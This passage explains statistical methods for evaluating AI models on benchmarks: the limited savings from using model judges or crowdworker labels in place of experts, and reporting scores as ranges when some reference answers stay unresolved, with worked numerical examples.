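They also calculated the largest possible saving factor on real data. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, it was below 2 for every model. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a far weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes/no verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

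Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges can raise the savings factor to at most 4. Sampling easy and hard questions separately may also help a little.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit applies when the non-expert labels come from a majority vote of crowdworkers. If the consensus label is less accurate than the model being evaluated, it can save at most half of the expert work. The experts' labels still have to be right, because if the experts share a mistaken belief, the correction moves the score towards the one their mistaken labels would give.

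### Reporting a range of scores

Some reference answers remain in doubt after every available check. HLE-Verified listed its unresolved questions as uncertain, and a benchmark maker can account for that uncertainty by reporting the score as a range.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and experts cannot settle the answers to 20 of them. A model gets 68 of the other 80 right. Its score on the full benchmark is between 68%, if it got all 20 unsettled questions wrong, and 88%, if it got them all right. Its accuracy on the settled questions is 85%, but that figure describes the whole benchmark only if the unsettled questions are about as hard for the model as the rest.

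Partial evidence can narrow the range. If experts have reduced one of the 20 questions to two possible answers and the model gave neither, it is certainly wrong on that question, and the top of the range falls to 87%. Questions with no single correct answer don't belong in the range, because no evidence could settle them. The maker should rewrite or remove them.

A range is easy to calculate, but it can be too wide to be useful. It also doesn't account for sampling error or for any wrong keys among the 80 questions that the experts consider settled.

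Two models with overlapping ranges can still be ranked in some cases. Suppose a second model gets 60 of the 80 settled questions right, so its range is 60% to 80%. If the two models gave the same answer to 14 of the 20 unsettled questions, those questions cannot change the gap between them. The other six can change it by at most six points in either direction, so the first model leads by between 2 and 14 points, whatever the true answers are.
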